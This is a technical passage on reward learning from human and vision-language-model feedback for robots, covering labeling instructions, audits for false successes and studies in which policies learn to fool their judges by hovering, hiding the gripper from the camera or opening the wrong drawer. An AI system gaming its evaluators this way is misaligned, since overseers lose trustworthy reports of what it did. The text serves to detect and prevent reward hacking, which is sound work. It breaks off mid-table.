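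Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether designers can get people to judge clips the way the reward model assumes. They used the delivery-van game from Knox and colleagues' earlier study and tried to steer people toward one of two rules. Under the first, the better clip earns more reward while it lasts, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Under the second, the better clip has less regret, meaning that its moves fall less short of the best available moves.

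The researchers tried three methods. The first displayed the relevant number beside each clip. The second trained people to calculate it, with a worked example and rounds of practice pairs with feedback. The third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers also trained people in one game and had them label in another, and they tried new questions in a version of the game with random outcomes. In that version they targeted a third rule, which counts both the reward earned and the change in the van's prospects.

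The table shows how often people's choices matched the target rule.

| Method | Target rule | People (method / control) | Control | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Reward in the clip | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Reward in the clip | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
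| Training in another game | Reward in the clip | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training in another game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Reward in the clip | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Changing the question, random outcomes | Reward and prospects | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Changing the question, random outcomes | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

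Displaying the number and training within the same game each had statistically significant effects for both rules. Training in another game and changing the question had significant effects only for reward in the clip. Changing the question costs almost nothing and raised agreement with that rule by about 10 percentage points, while training raised it by about 22. Training also roughly doubled session length, from about 15 to 30 minutes, judging by the researchers' pay rates.

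The smaller groups leave a lot of uncertainty. Each person labeled about 50 pairs, and the significance tests treat those labels as independent, although labels from the same person tend to be similar. The researchers removed 19 of 49 participants from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment for failing attention or comprehension checks. A designer who uses similar checks should expect to recruit many more people than will pass them.

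Training also made people more decisive. The control group answered "can't tell" on 27 of 500 pairs, compared with 3 of 500 for people trained to count the reward in the clip. This helps when the clips contain all the information needed. When the grip is hidden, though, trained labelers could pick a wrong answer where they should have said "can't tell".

Labelers' answers sometimes matched a rule more closely without producing a better reward model. After people learned to count the reward in each clip, the reward functions fitted to their answers performed poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that the randomly chosen pairs lacked some needed comparisons, which instructions can't supply. Performance improved when they added 50 pairs with computed labels.

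Showing labelers a number doesn't guarantee that they will follow it, either. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot clips with each clip's true return shown above it as a tiebreaker. In some ambiguous pairs, most of them chose the clip with the lower return because the other robot looked clumsy or indirect. A labeler might similarly ignore a contact reading if hovering looked more graceful than grasping.

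The participants in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' study knew the true reward and could see the whole map. The study therefore shows that instructions can change which rule people apply, but not that instructions help people detect a failure the camera hides. The researchers leave robots to future work. They also thought about asking people to consider "only exactly what happened during the path", which is close to the 2017 rule, but chose a different question by vote and never tested this one.

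### A short sheet for a grasping task

The following instruction sheet is for labelers comparing clips of a robot that should pick up a ball. It assumes that some clips are long enough or start late enough to show the lift.

1. Watch both clips to the end. Count the ball as held only if you see it off the table and moving with the gripper.
2. If only one clip shows the ball held, choose that clip. If both do, choose the one that holds it longer.
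3. If the hand or arm hides whether the ball is held, press "hidden" and mark the clip. Don't guess from the position of the hand. If the other clip clearly shows the ball held, choose that one instead.
4. The hand may cover the ball for part of a clip, as long as you later see the ball held.
5. If both clips clearly fail, choose the gripper that gets closer to the ball, but only if you can see the space between them. Otherwise press "tie".
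6. If you don't understand a clip for any other reason, press "can't tell".

When a labeler answers "hidden", the software sends the pair for a second view. If there is no second view, it counts the hidden clip as a failure, equal to a clip that shows a miss. It discards only the "can't tell" answers.

With the instruction sheet, labelers judge whether the ball leaves the table instead of judging contact, which the camera may not show. The comparison table shows the sheet alongside a simple instruction to choose the clip that looks closer to a successful grasp.

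| Pair | Likely answer under the simple instruction | Result under the sheet without a second view |
|---|---|---|
| Hover and a hand waving in empty space | Hover | Tie |
| Hover and a visible lift | Nearly a guess if the hover is convincing | Visible lift |
| Hover and a real grasp that hides the ball | A guess | Tie |
| Real grasp that hides the ball and a visible miss | Real grasp | Tie |

The hover no longer has an advantage in the first two rows, where it scores no better than waving and worse than a real lift. The drawback is in the fourth row, where a real grasp gets no credit either.

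The fifth instruction is a compromise that gives credit for closeness only when the gap is visible. If one attempt in twenty succeeds, only about 68 of 700 random pairs will include a success, so the policy would learn very little if labelers called all other pairs ties. But credit for closeness can bring back the trick, because ranking behaviors doesn't set how far apart their rewards are. Suppose labelers prefer a hover to waving exactly as reliably as they prefer a grasp to a hover, and each comparison comes up equally often. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the hover a reward halfway between those for waving and grasping, which may be enough to make hovering worthwhile for a policy that can do it for most of the episode.

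The instructions also depend on labelers following them almost without exception in the early stages. Suppose labelers forget the third instruction and approve one hover in ten. Hovering then has an apparent return of roughly 0.1, more than the 0.05 earned by real attempts that succeed one time in twenty. The designer can check for this before training by inserting posed hovers among the practice clips and counting how many the labelers approve. If the true approval rate were 5 percent, the chance of seeing no approvals in 59 independent tests would be only about 5 percent. At 4 seconds each, those tests take about four minutes. Any approval is a reason to improve the instructions or the view before training starts.

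Worked examples should help labelers apply the sheet. In *Uni-RLHF*, crowd workers labeled clips from a simulated driving task under three conditions: with a task description alone, with five expert-labeled examples and explanations added, and with checks against expert answers as well. Each addition improved accuracy, and the full procedure reached 98 percent agreement with the experts. For grasping, the expert answers should come from the simulator's record or a clear side view, because the training camera's view might fool experts too.

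### When a strict rule teaches the robot to show off

Penalizing hidden outcomes prevents the hover from winning, but it also encourages overjustification. In the earlier example, a grasp held up to the camera had to succeed more than half the time to score higher than the reliable grasp behind the arm. If labelers count a hidden grasp as a failure, its apparent return is zero, so any displayed grasp that occasionally works scores higher, even if the hidden one succeeds 90 percent of the time.

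The incentive can also disrupt the work after the grasp. Suppose a robot should drop balls into a bin, but the sheet rewards every clip in which a ball is visibly held. The robot gets more reward by holding one ball in front of the camera than by putting it away, since the reward stops once the ball is out of sight. Even a robot that finishes the job may waste time displaying each ball. If moving a ball takes five clips and displaying it adds one, the robot moves 10 balls in 60 clips instead of 12.

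The designer can avoid much of this by building the display into the test, so the policy doesn't have to learn it. The program that raises the arm after each attempt can also turn the gripper to a fixed position where the camera can see the ball. Labelers judge the grasp from that footage, so the policy gains nothing by displaying the ball during the attempt. If the movement doesn't cause any drops, the hidden grasp earns 0.9, the displayed grasp 0.7 and the hover 0, which matches their true returns. For the bin task, the instructions should also tell labelers to rank a ball in the bin above one in the gripper, and a camera has to show the inside of the bin.

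Some tasks don't allow such a pause. For example, a robot inserting a plug can't pull it out to show the camera without undoing its work. For these tasks, a second camera view or a direct measurement is better than a stricter instruction, because it shows the labeler the result without changing how the robot works.

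## Checking during training that approval still tracks success

A camera view and labeling instructions that work at the start of training can fail later, because the policy keeps producing new behavior. The designer therefore has to collect labels throughout training and periodically check whether the clips that labelers approve show real successes.

### Online and offline labeling

Offline labeling, in which all comparisons come from the start of training, caused the endless rallies that Christiano and colleagues saw in Pong. An untrained player misses most balls, so a reward model fitted to early clips can learn that missing is bad without learning that getting the ball past the opponent is good. Once the policy stops missing, it spends its time in rallies that the early labels barely covered, and the learned reward doesn't favor ending them.

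Online labeling supplies the missing comparisons because labelers see clips from the current policy. For the Atari games, Christiano's team also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels had enough influence after the policy's behavior changed.

Even labels collected during training can lag behind changes in the policy. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) collected 500 comparisons at the start and 6,300 more over 50 million steps. By their formula, about 1,800 of these later comparisons came in the first tenth of training and about 250 in the last tenth. Human labelers worked in batches roughly every six hours, or about every 1.2 million agent steps. A trick that appears late can therefore become established before many labelers see it.

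Fresh labels also can't correct a trick, such as a convincing hover, that labelers approve every time they see it.

### Training against a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play nine Atari games. Each agent first imitated recordings of an expert player, then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In most experiments, a program labeled the comparisons using the game's score, so the researchers knew the labels were correct.

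They then took the reward model from the best run of each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than agents trained with online labels in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behavior that the reward model overrated.

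The original agents had trained alongside the reward model without getting stuck in these loopholes. When an agent began to exploit one, the behavior appeared in the clips and the next labels corrected the reward. Performance sometimes dropped for a while as predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. They conclude that online feedback effectively prevents it in Atari games. But most of the labels came from a program that could not be fooled by appearances, so the result does not extend to failures that look like successes.

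A designer who has finished training one policy should not use its reward model to train another without collecting new labels. The designer can still stress-test a frozen copy of the reward model by training a disposable policy against it and checking the highest-scoring clips for failures. This takes computing time but no extra comparisons, and it may expose loopholes that the main policy has not reached yet.

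### What human labels did to the learned reward

Ibarz and colleagues compared the learned reward with the game's score by adding up both over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. In Enduro, the reward matched the score well with both human and computed labels. In Q\*bert, the reward model trained on human labels missed small differences over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but it matched the score well over 1,000 steps.

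Approval tracked the game score poorly in Montezuma's Revenge, Pong and Breakout, and agents trained on human labels scored clearly worse in these games than agents trained on computed labels. In Montezuma's Revenge, labelers punished deaths, although the game doesn't deduct points for them, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, labelers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could then benefit from dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

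Labelers also favored clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. They apparently meant to encourage exploration, but the agent got trapped repeating fruitless movements that earned their approval. A better camera would not have helped, because the labelers could already see the screen clearly. Their answers differed from the score because they were rewarding something else.

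### Random mistakes and consistent ones

The human labelers also made random mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of their answers. To measure the effect, Ibarz and colleagues added mistakes to the computed labels at several rates. Rates of 5 to 10 percent did little harm in most games but significantly lowered the score in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes and the consistent punishment of deaths therefore both contributed to the poor result with human labels in that game.

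Montezuma's Revenge is probably sensitive to labeling mistakes because the agent rarely scores. If only one pair in twenty includes a scoring event, 340 of 6,800 pairs are informative about scoring and the other 6,460 should be ties. Labelers who wrongly pick a winner in 10 percent of those ties would add 646 false preferences, almost twice the number of informative pairs.

More labels reduce the effect of random mistakes but strengthen a consistent error. The table shows the chance that most of several independent labelers choose a hover over a real grasp, first if each makes a mistake 10 percent of the time and then if the camera angle misleads each 60 percent of the time.

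| Labelers | Majority wrong with 10% mistakes | Majority wrong when the view misleads 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 68% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 75% |
| 101 | Practically never | 98% |

The designer can't tell from agreement among labelers whether the policy is succeeding or only appears to be, and so needs evidence about the outcome that does not depend on the labelers' view.

### How video judgments compare with recorded outcomes

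Several recent robot studies compare judgments made from recordings with outcomes logged by people on site or by a simulator. Most of the judges are vision-language models, so the results don't directly measure human error, but they show which outcomes are hard to determine from video.

The largest comparison, *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), tested 13 models as judges of 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public datasets. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 50 percent. The best model reached 77 percent. Models did well when an object's movement showed whether the attempt had succeeded, and poorly when success depended on contact. On a dataset of precise assembly tasks, none scored above 60 percent. The researchers examined one strong model's reasoning and found that it tended to default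 to success when the evidence was ambiguous.

The outcome labels in *FailBench* come from the original datasets and vary in quality. One dataset doesn't document how its labels were verified. The labels have clearer origins in another, *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which has operator scores for 2,518 attempts by low-cost robot arms, each filmed by three cameras. These scores are still human judgments, not sensor measurements, but the operators were with the robots and scored each attempt as it finished.

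Chen (*RoboJev*, 2026) used part of that dataset to train and test a specialized video judge. It reached 95.2 percent balanced accuracy on 268 new attempts by the same type of robot, but only 78.2 percent on 459 attempts from labs and robots outside its robot-specific training data. A judge that is reliable on one setup can therefore be wrong far more often on another. Chen had inspected the test sets while developing the model, so the scores may be somewhat inflated.

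*Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, judging from 12 frames per clip, agreed with the simulator's own success checks on 209 of 256 clips. The test in *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) was harder because a robot moved many items in each episode and an automated detector had to find every successful placement. The detector and the on-site operator disagreed in about 40 percent of roughly 995 episodes.

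| Judge | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 13 models tested by Navasardyan and colleagues | Labels from the original datasets | 77% (balanced) |
| The same test, precise assembly only | Labels from the original dataset | 60% (balanced) |
| Chen's judge, familiar type of robot | On-site operators | 95.2% (balanced) |
| GPT-6 Astra, four frames, same attempts | On-site operators | 93.3% (balanced) |
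| Chen's judge, unfamiliar labs and robots | Recorded outcomes | 78.2% (balanced) |
| GPT-5.4, 12 frames | Simulator | 81.6% |
| Detector used by Arkhangelskiy | On-site operator's log | About 60% of episodes |

The rows use different tasks, models and numbers of frames, so they don't rank the judges. *FailBench* also did not include GPT-6 Astra.

Chen had one person label 200 videos, one from each of 200 datasets published by robot hobbyists and researchers. The person could not tell whether the robot had succeeded in almost a third of the videos (65). Chen's judge was 93.3 percent accurate, a figure that covers only the other 135 videos. Leaving out unclear clips would inflate an audit's results in the same way.

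Even a fairly accurate video judge is a poor substitute for an audit when failures are uncommon. Suppose 10 of 100 clips are failures and a judge is right 77 percent of the time on both successes and failures. On average, it would correctly flag about 8 of the failures but also wrongly flag about 21 of the 90 successes, so the estimated failure rate would be near 28 percent when the true rate is 10 percent.

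### How to run an audit

An audit measures how often labelers approve clips in which someone with full information can see that the robot failed. The procedure below uses the clips with the highest predicted reward, because behavior that fools labelers tends to appear there first.

1. Save the current policy and reward model. Run the policy for at least a hundred new episodes from varied starting positions, and record the simulator state, any contact sensors and all the cameras.
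2. Score the recordings with the reward model and take the highest-scoring clip from each episode.
3. Show these clips to labelers from the training camera, and ask whether each one shows a success.
4. Have a reviewer who knows neither the labelers' answers nor the predicted rewards judge the same moments with everything available, including the rest of the episode. Write down the rule for success in advance, for example that the ball must stay at least 5 cm above the table for a full second.
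5. Divide the number of approved clips that failed by the number of approved clips. This is the false-success rate.

If labelers approve 60 of 100 clips and the reviewer finds that 9 of the 60 are failures, the false-success rate is 15 percent. The reviewer should also check the 40 rejected clips. If 6 of those show successes, the policy may abandon some good behavior because labelers rejected it.

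High-scoring clips don't represent everything the policy does, so the reviewer also needs a random sample of episodes to estimate the overall success rate. That rate can rise while false successes become more common, so the reviewer needs to track both.

In a simulator, a short program can do much of the reviewing. For physical robots, *ArmnetBench v0.1* estimates that its operators spent about 10 seconds of active work per attempt resetting the scene and scoring. At that rate, 60 attempts take 10 minutes of a person's time and 300 take 50 minutes, plus the robot's running time.

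Checking whether a robot succeeded often takes more than one kind of evidence. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) studied simulated episodes that the robot had wrongly logged as successes. Data from the robot's joints revealed almost all of these errors when the task was to transfer a cube, but only some when it was to insert a peg. A detector that used images closed most of the gap. Bedi warns that the joint data worked because of velocity differences too small for real sensors to measure, so a physical robot's joint readings would probably reveal less.

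Reviewers with good information still make mistakes. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), evaluators scored real robots without knowing which policy they were watching. A separate group rechecked about 27 percent of nearly 2,700 attempts. The two groups disagreed about success in 2.31 percent of cases, and about detailed questions, such as whether the robot had dropped an apple, in 6.25 percent of cases. If reviewers are wrong about that often, human review alone can't establish a false-success rate of 1 percent. The designer needs sensor data or a second reviewer for the doubtful clips.

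### How many clips to audit

If the true false-success rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent approved clips is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an audit finds no false successes, the upper limit on their rate is 4.9 percent for 60 clips and 1.0 percent for 300. The table also gives the limits for audits that do find false successes, at the same 95 percent confidence.

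| False successes found | Upper limit with 60 clips | Upper limit with 300 clips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 2.6% |

An audit of 60 approved clips can miss a trick that the policy has only begun to use. If 2 percent of approved clips are false successes, the audit sample will contain none of them about 30 percent of the time.

The procedure takes only one clip from each episode because the clips must also be independent. Arkhangelskiy points out that events within an episode share the same starting positions, visual conditions and policy state, so treating them as separate trials makes the results seem too certain. Suppose the 60 clips come from 12 episodes, five from each, and the correlation between outcomes in the same episode is 0.5. The clips carry about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the limit after a clean audit rises from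 4.9 to about 14 percent.

The limit applies only to the audited policy, so the designer has to repeat the audit as training continues. In a run with a few hundred comparisons, auditing after each major batch of labels is practical. The designer should also audit whenever one of the following signs appears.

### Warning signs between audits

The clearest sign that approval no longer tracks success is predicted reward that keeps rising while audited success stays flat, as in the frozen-model experiments. However, Ibarz and colleagues rescaled the learned reward every 100,000 steps to give it a fixed average and spread over the labeled clips, so values from different stages of training are not directly comparable. A better test is to score clips from the old and new policies with the same reward model. With 100 random episodes per audit and a success rate near 30 percent, a difference of up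 to about 13 percentage points between two audits could be chance.

Another sign is behavior that appears mostly from one camera angle. The designer can count how often the hand hides the ball at the end of an attempt, as seen from the training camera and from a camera to the side. If the hand hides it in 70 percent of attempts from the training camera but only 20 percent from the side, the policy may have learned to block the view. That direction may also be the easiest one for the robot to reach from, so the count justifies an audit but doesn't prove the policy learned a trick.

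Labelers may also change their answers when they get another view. To test this, the designer shows them 50 pairs from the training camera, then shows the same pairs later with a second view added. Some answers will change because people are inconsistent, so the designer should also repeat a second group of pairs with no new view. If 15 answers change and 14 of them switch away from the hover, chance is an unlikely explanation, since 15 fair coin flips would give at least 14 heads only about once in 2,000 tries.

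### What to do when approval and success come apart

The designer should first stop updating the policy, because further training on a faulty reward strengthens the behavior that exploits it. The right repair depends on whether labelers also approve the behavior.

| Predicted reward | Labelers' approval | Audited success | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Flat | Flat | The reward model overrates behavior that labelers reject | Label more clips of that behavior and retrain the reward model |
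| Rises | Rises | Flat | Labelers approve failures | Change the view, relabel the affected pairs and retrain the reward model |
| Rises | Rises | Falls, although approved clips show real successes | The policy gave up a better method that labelers couldn't see | Make that method visible, relabel it and retrain the reward model |

When the camera angle misled the labelers, the designer has to change it before relabeling. If 150 of 700 pairs show a hand near the ball, relabeling them from the new angle at 4 seconds each takes ten minutes. Without footage from that angle, the designer has to delete those pairs and collect new ones. Waiting for old labels to expire is too slow. In the Atari setup of Christiano and colleagues, a wrong label stayed in use until 3,000 newer ones had arrived, more than half of the 5,500 collected in the run.

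When labelers reward the wrong thing, as in Montezuma's Revenge, the designer should correct their instructions before they relabel. Showing them the clips from a different view would not change their preference for avoiding deaths.

After retraining the reward model, the designer should test it on the false successes from the audit and on confirmed successes from the same stage of the task. If it still gives a hover nearly the same score as a grasp, training the policy further will probably bring the hover back. These clips are worth keeping as a permanent test for every later version of the reward model.

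The designer may also need to return the policy to a version saved before the trick spread, or restart training if no such version exists, because a policy that hovers in nearly every episode produces few real grasps for labelers to prefer. When the trick is still rare, continuing with the corrected reward may be enough, since the agents in Ibarz and colleagues' online experiments recovered from temporary drops without a restart. No study has compared these options for a policy that fooled its labelers, so the designer has to check whether the repair worked in the next audit, using new episodes.

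## When a vision-language model judges the video

Labeling robot videos takes so much time that researchers increasingly use vision-language models to score them instead. A model can score every attempt a robot makes, whereas human labelers see only a small sample. But if the model scores a failure as a success, a policy can learn to produce that failure, just as the robot hand learned to fool its labelers.

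### How a model takes the labeler's place

In some methods, a VLM compares two clips in place of a human labeler, and a reward model learns from its answers. Other methods give the VLM a written goal and frames from a video, then use the score it returns as the policy's reward. General-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 can do this from a prompt alone. Researchers have also built specialized judges by training VLMs further on robot videos with known outcomes.

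A model that gets the same footage as a labeler also can't detect hidden contact or what happens after the video ends, and it has the same weak depth cues. It may get less information than a person would. Robometer, one of the specialized judges, gets eight frames per attempt, so it would miss a ball that slips and settles again between two frames.

Researchers also usually leave the judge unchanged while the policy trains. When the policy finds behavior that the VLM overrates, no new labels correct the error. The frozen reward models in the Atari experiments had the same weakness.

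### Training robots on a model's score alone

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, tested whether robots could learn with a model as their only source of reward. They trained a VLM, also called SOLE-R1, to briefly explain what had changed at each step of a video and then score progress from −100 to 100. Its training videos included failures made by inserting random actions into simulated demonstrations and playing parts of real ones backward.

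The policies began with random actions and had no demonstrations. The 40 tasks included picking up a can, closing a drawer and pulling a lever. Most were simulated, and six used a physical robot. With SOLE-R1 as the judge, policies reached at least 50 percent success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini. With specialized judges that don't write out their reasoning, including Robometer, policies almost never succeeded outside one group of simulated tasks. The simulated results average three training runs each, but the physical robot had only one run per task.

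Schroeder and colleagues compared each policy's progress scores with its true success to find out why policies failed. Failed policies judged by GPT-5 and the Gemini models often earned high scores despite almost no true success. Those judged by SOLE-R1 more often earned low scores, so they failed because they had too little guidance to learn from, not because they fooled the judge.

The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and gave each failure one main cause:

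| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Ambiguous object state in an incomplete view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Gave credit for looking close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Imagined a success | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

SOLE-R1 has the largest share of errors from ambiguous views, but that doesn't mean it handles them worst. When the view left unclear whether the gripper held an object, SOLE-R1 tended to give a low score, which slows learning but doesn't reward a false success. The percentages are shares of each judge's errors, so a judge that rarely reports a false success must have larger shares of other errors. The paper doesn't report how many of the 100 attempts belonged to each judge.

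The general-purpose models sometimes mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper near an object for a grasp. Policies then learned to place the camera or the objects so the task looked finished. One of the cameras was on the robot's wrist, so a policy could change that view by moving the arm.

Training on realistic failures made SOLE-R1 harder to fool. When Schroeder and colleagues retrained it without the random-action failures, using only successful demonstrations and partly reversed versions of them, policies earned high scores by hovering near objects, lining up with them or hiding the failure from view. Removing the written reasoning instead made the scores flatter and noisier, and more policies failed for lack of guidance.

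### Wrong scores for drawers and a toy

In *ROBOREWARD*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to score a whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). They compared 22 models on 2,831 robot videos with scores that people had checked. Their best model, RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics.

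The paper shows three serious mistakes by the Gemini model. It gave a score of 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed and only 2 to one that opened it. It also gave a 5 to a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel instead of placing it there. When the researchers asked it to describe the videos, the model said that the robot gripped the handle in the failed drawer attempt and placed the toy on the towel, neither of which happened. Its description of the successful attempt ended before the drawer opened.

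Lee and colleagues call such mistakes "easy for humans to catch". That claim is convincing for the drawers but less so for the toy, because they call the toy "obviously hovering" in one place and its final frame ambiguous in another.

The researchers also trained a physical robot on both tasks, using rewards from each judge or from a person. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Moving the toy | Opening the drawer |
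|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

With so few trials, the gap between the person and RoboReward 8B could be due to chance, but the Gemini model's gap on the toy task is too large for chance to explain. The paper doesn't specify whether the person watched only the video or could also see the robot directly, so part of the person's advantage may have come from a better view.

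### Scores that change with the wording

A model's score can also depend on the wording of the goal. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) paired 2,390 robot videos with 21,673 paraphrased instructions. In their opening example, the same video gets 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". The researchers counted how often the same video got a failing score (1 or 2) with at least one paraphrase and a passing score (4 or 5) with another.

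GPT-5.1 contradicted itself on 15 percent of videos when the paraphrases only replaced words, and on 30 percent when they restated an action as a goal or a goal as an action. With the second kind of paraphrase, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite contradicted itself on 61 percent of videos, and the smaller RoboReward model on 9 percent. RoboReward had an advantage because the test videos came from the same collection as its training data, although the tasks were different. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were not reliably more consistent.

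Consistency mattered when Jeung and colleagues had models choose the best of 20 attempts at a task. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same average error, but Claude's judgments contradicted each other much less often. The attempts Claude chose averaged a true score of 3.98, compared with 3.22 for Gemini's choices and 3.16 for random ones.

A training run normally uses one wording throughout, so the policy doesn't receive contradictory scores for the same attempt. But the designer may happen to choose a wording under which the judge consistently passes a failure. To catch this, the designer can have the judge score known successes and failures under several wordings before training. Averaging scores over paraphrases also reduced contradictions, but it requires more queries. Jeung and colleagues found that training the judge to give an attempt the same score under every paraphrase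 worked better, cutting contradictions from 20 to 6 percent for one small model on the hardest paraphrases.

### When success and a hidden failure rise together

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a robot can learn to do the wrong thing more often even when the judge separates successes from failures well and the robot's success rate rises during training. Those two signs might lead a designer to trust the judge.

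In their simulated task, a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers counted a wrong-drawer failure if the robot failed the task but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. They trained the same starting policy either on Robometer's estimate of the chance of success or on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened.

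Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9, and the wrong-drawer rate rose in all five runs. Training on RoboReward 8B raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6. Training on the simulator's measure raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, with a margin of error of 3.6.

Both judges' scores depended on the kind of task but not on which drawer the instruction named. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to the top drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. RoboReward 8B did too, although its training included successful videos with deliberately mismatched instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, Robometer's scores fell almost to zero.

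### Why the overall score hid the fault

A common measure of a judge is the chance that it scores a random success higher than a random failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Robometer got 0.850 on attempts by the starting policy, but only 0.539 when the failures were wrong-drawer openings.

The overall figure is an average weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Of 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer openings, or 17 percent. The other 352 were mostly attempts that made little progress, and against them Robometer scored 0.914:

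$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

The many obvious failures hid the judge's near-chance performance on the few that looked like success. Lee and colleagues had found that more accurate judges led to more successful policies in simulation. That doesn't rule out this fault, because they measured success and not whether a particular kind of failure also became more common.

### Which outcomes grow during training

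Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard model in which training raises the reward but penalizes the policy for moving far from its starting behavior. If *r*(τ) is the reward for an attempt τ, the best policy under that penalty produces attempts with probability

$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto p_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the reward change the policy more. When the policy changes only a little, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is higher than the average for the attempts it can replace. On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other attempt, so we compare its average reward with the average for all attempts.

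The table applies the formula with 1/β = 2, as if every attempt scored the average for its outcome.

| Outcome | Share at the start | Average Robometer score | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | about 0.18 | 47% |

Wrong-drawer failures become more common even though they score slightly below successes, because their score of 0.61 is well above the overall average of 0.32. When Luo and colleagues applied the formula to the individual scores, it predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. The measured rises over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula only accounts for changes in how often existing behavior occurs, but real training also creates new behavior.

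In the earlier grasping example, the best policy hovered if the hover scored higher than real attempts did on average. A false success can also spread for a while even when it isn't the policy's best option. It stops spreading once better behavior raises the average score above the false success's score, as long as the policy produces enough of that behavior.

Stronger training can make the outcome worse if false successes get the highest scores. In a separate experiment, the policy could choose only among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steered its movements. In one run against Robometer, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

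Luo and colleagues also tested the rule on a task where a robot had to stack a red cube on a block while ignoring a second cube. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the wrong cube competed directly with stacking the right one. Robometer tended to score stacks higher when the cube came from a particular position. Before training, the researchers predicted that wrong stacks would increase in only one of three arrangements, the one with an almost identical red cube in that position. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

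The rule predicted correctly in all nine studies across the drawer and stacking tasks, and seven of those predictions were made before training. The check needed 120 to 512 attempts by the starting policy, compared with 5,040 attempts for one training run. Someone still has to think of each kind of false success in advance and label it, and the check can't flag a kind that the starting policy never produces.

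### Removing the reward for the wrong drawer

To fix Robometer's score, Luo and colleagues copied the simulator's state after each attempt and put every object the instruction didn't name back in its original position. They rendered the frames again and had Robometer score the new ones. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new frames showed the drawer back where it started, so the attempt no longer looked like progress. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average for all attempts.

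The researchers also ran the simulation-trained policies on a physical robot, with 120 trials for the starting policy and for each type of reward.

| Reward used in training | Success in simulation | Wrong drawer in simulation | Success on the robot | Wrong drawer on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
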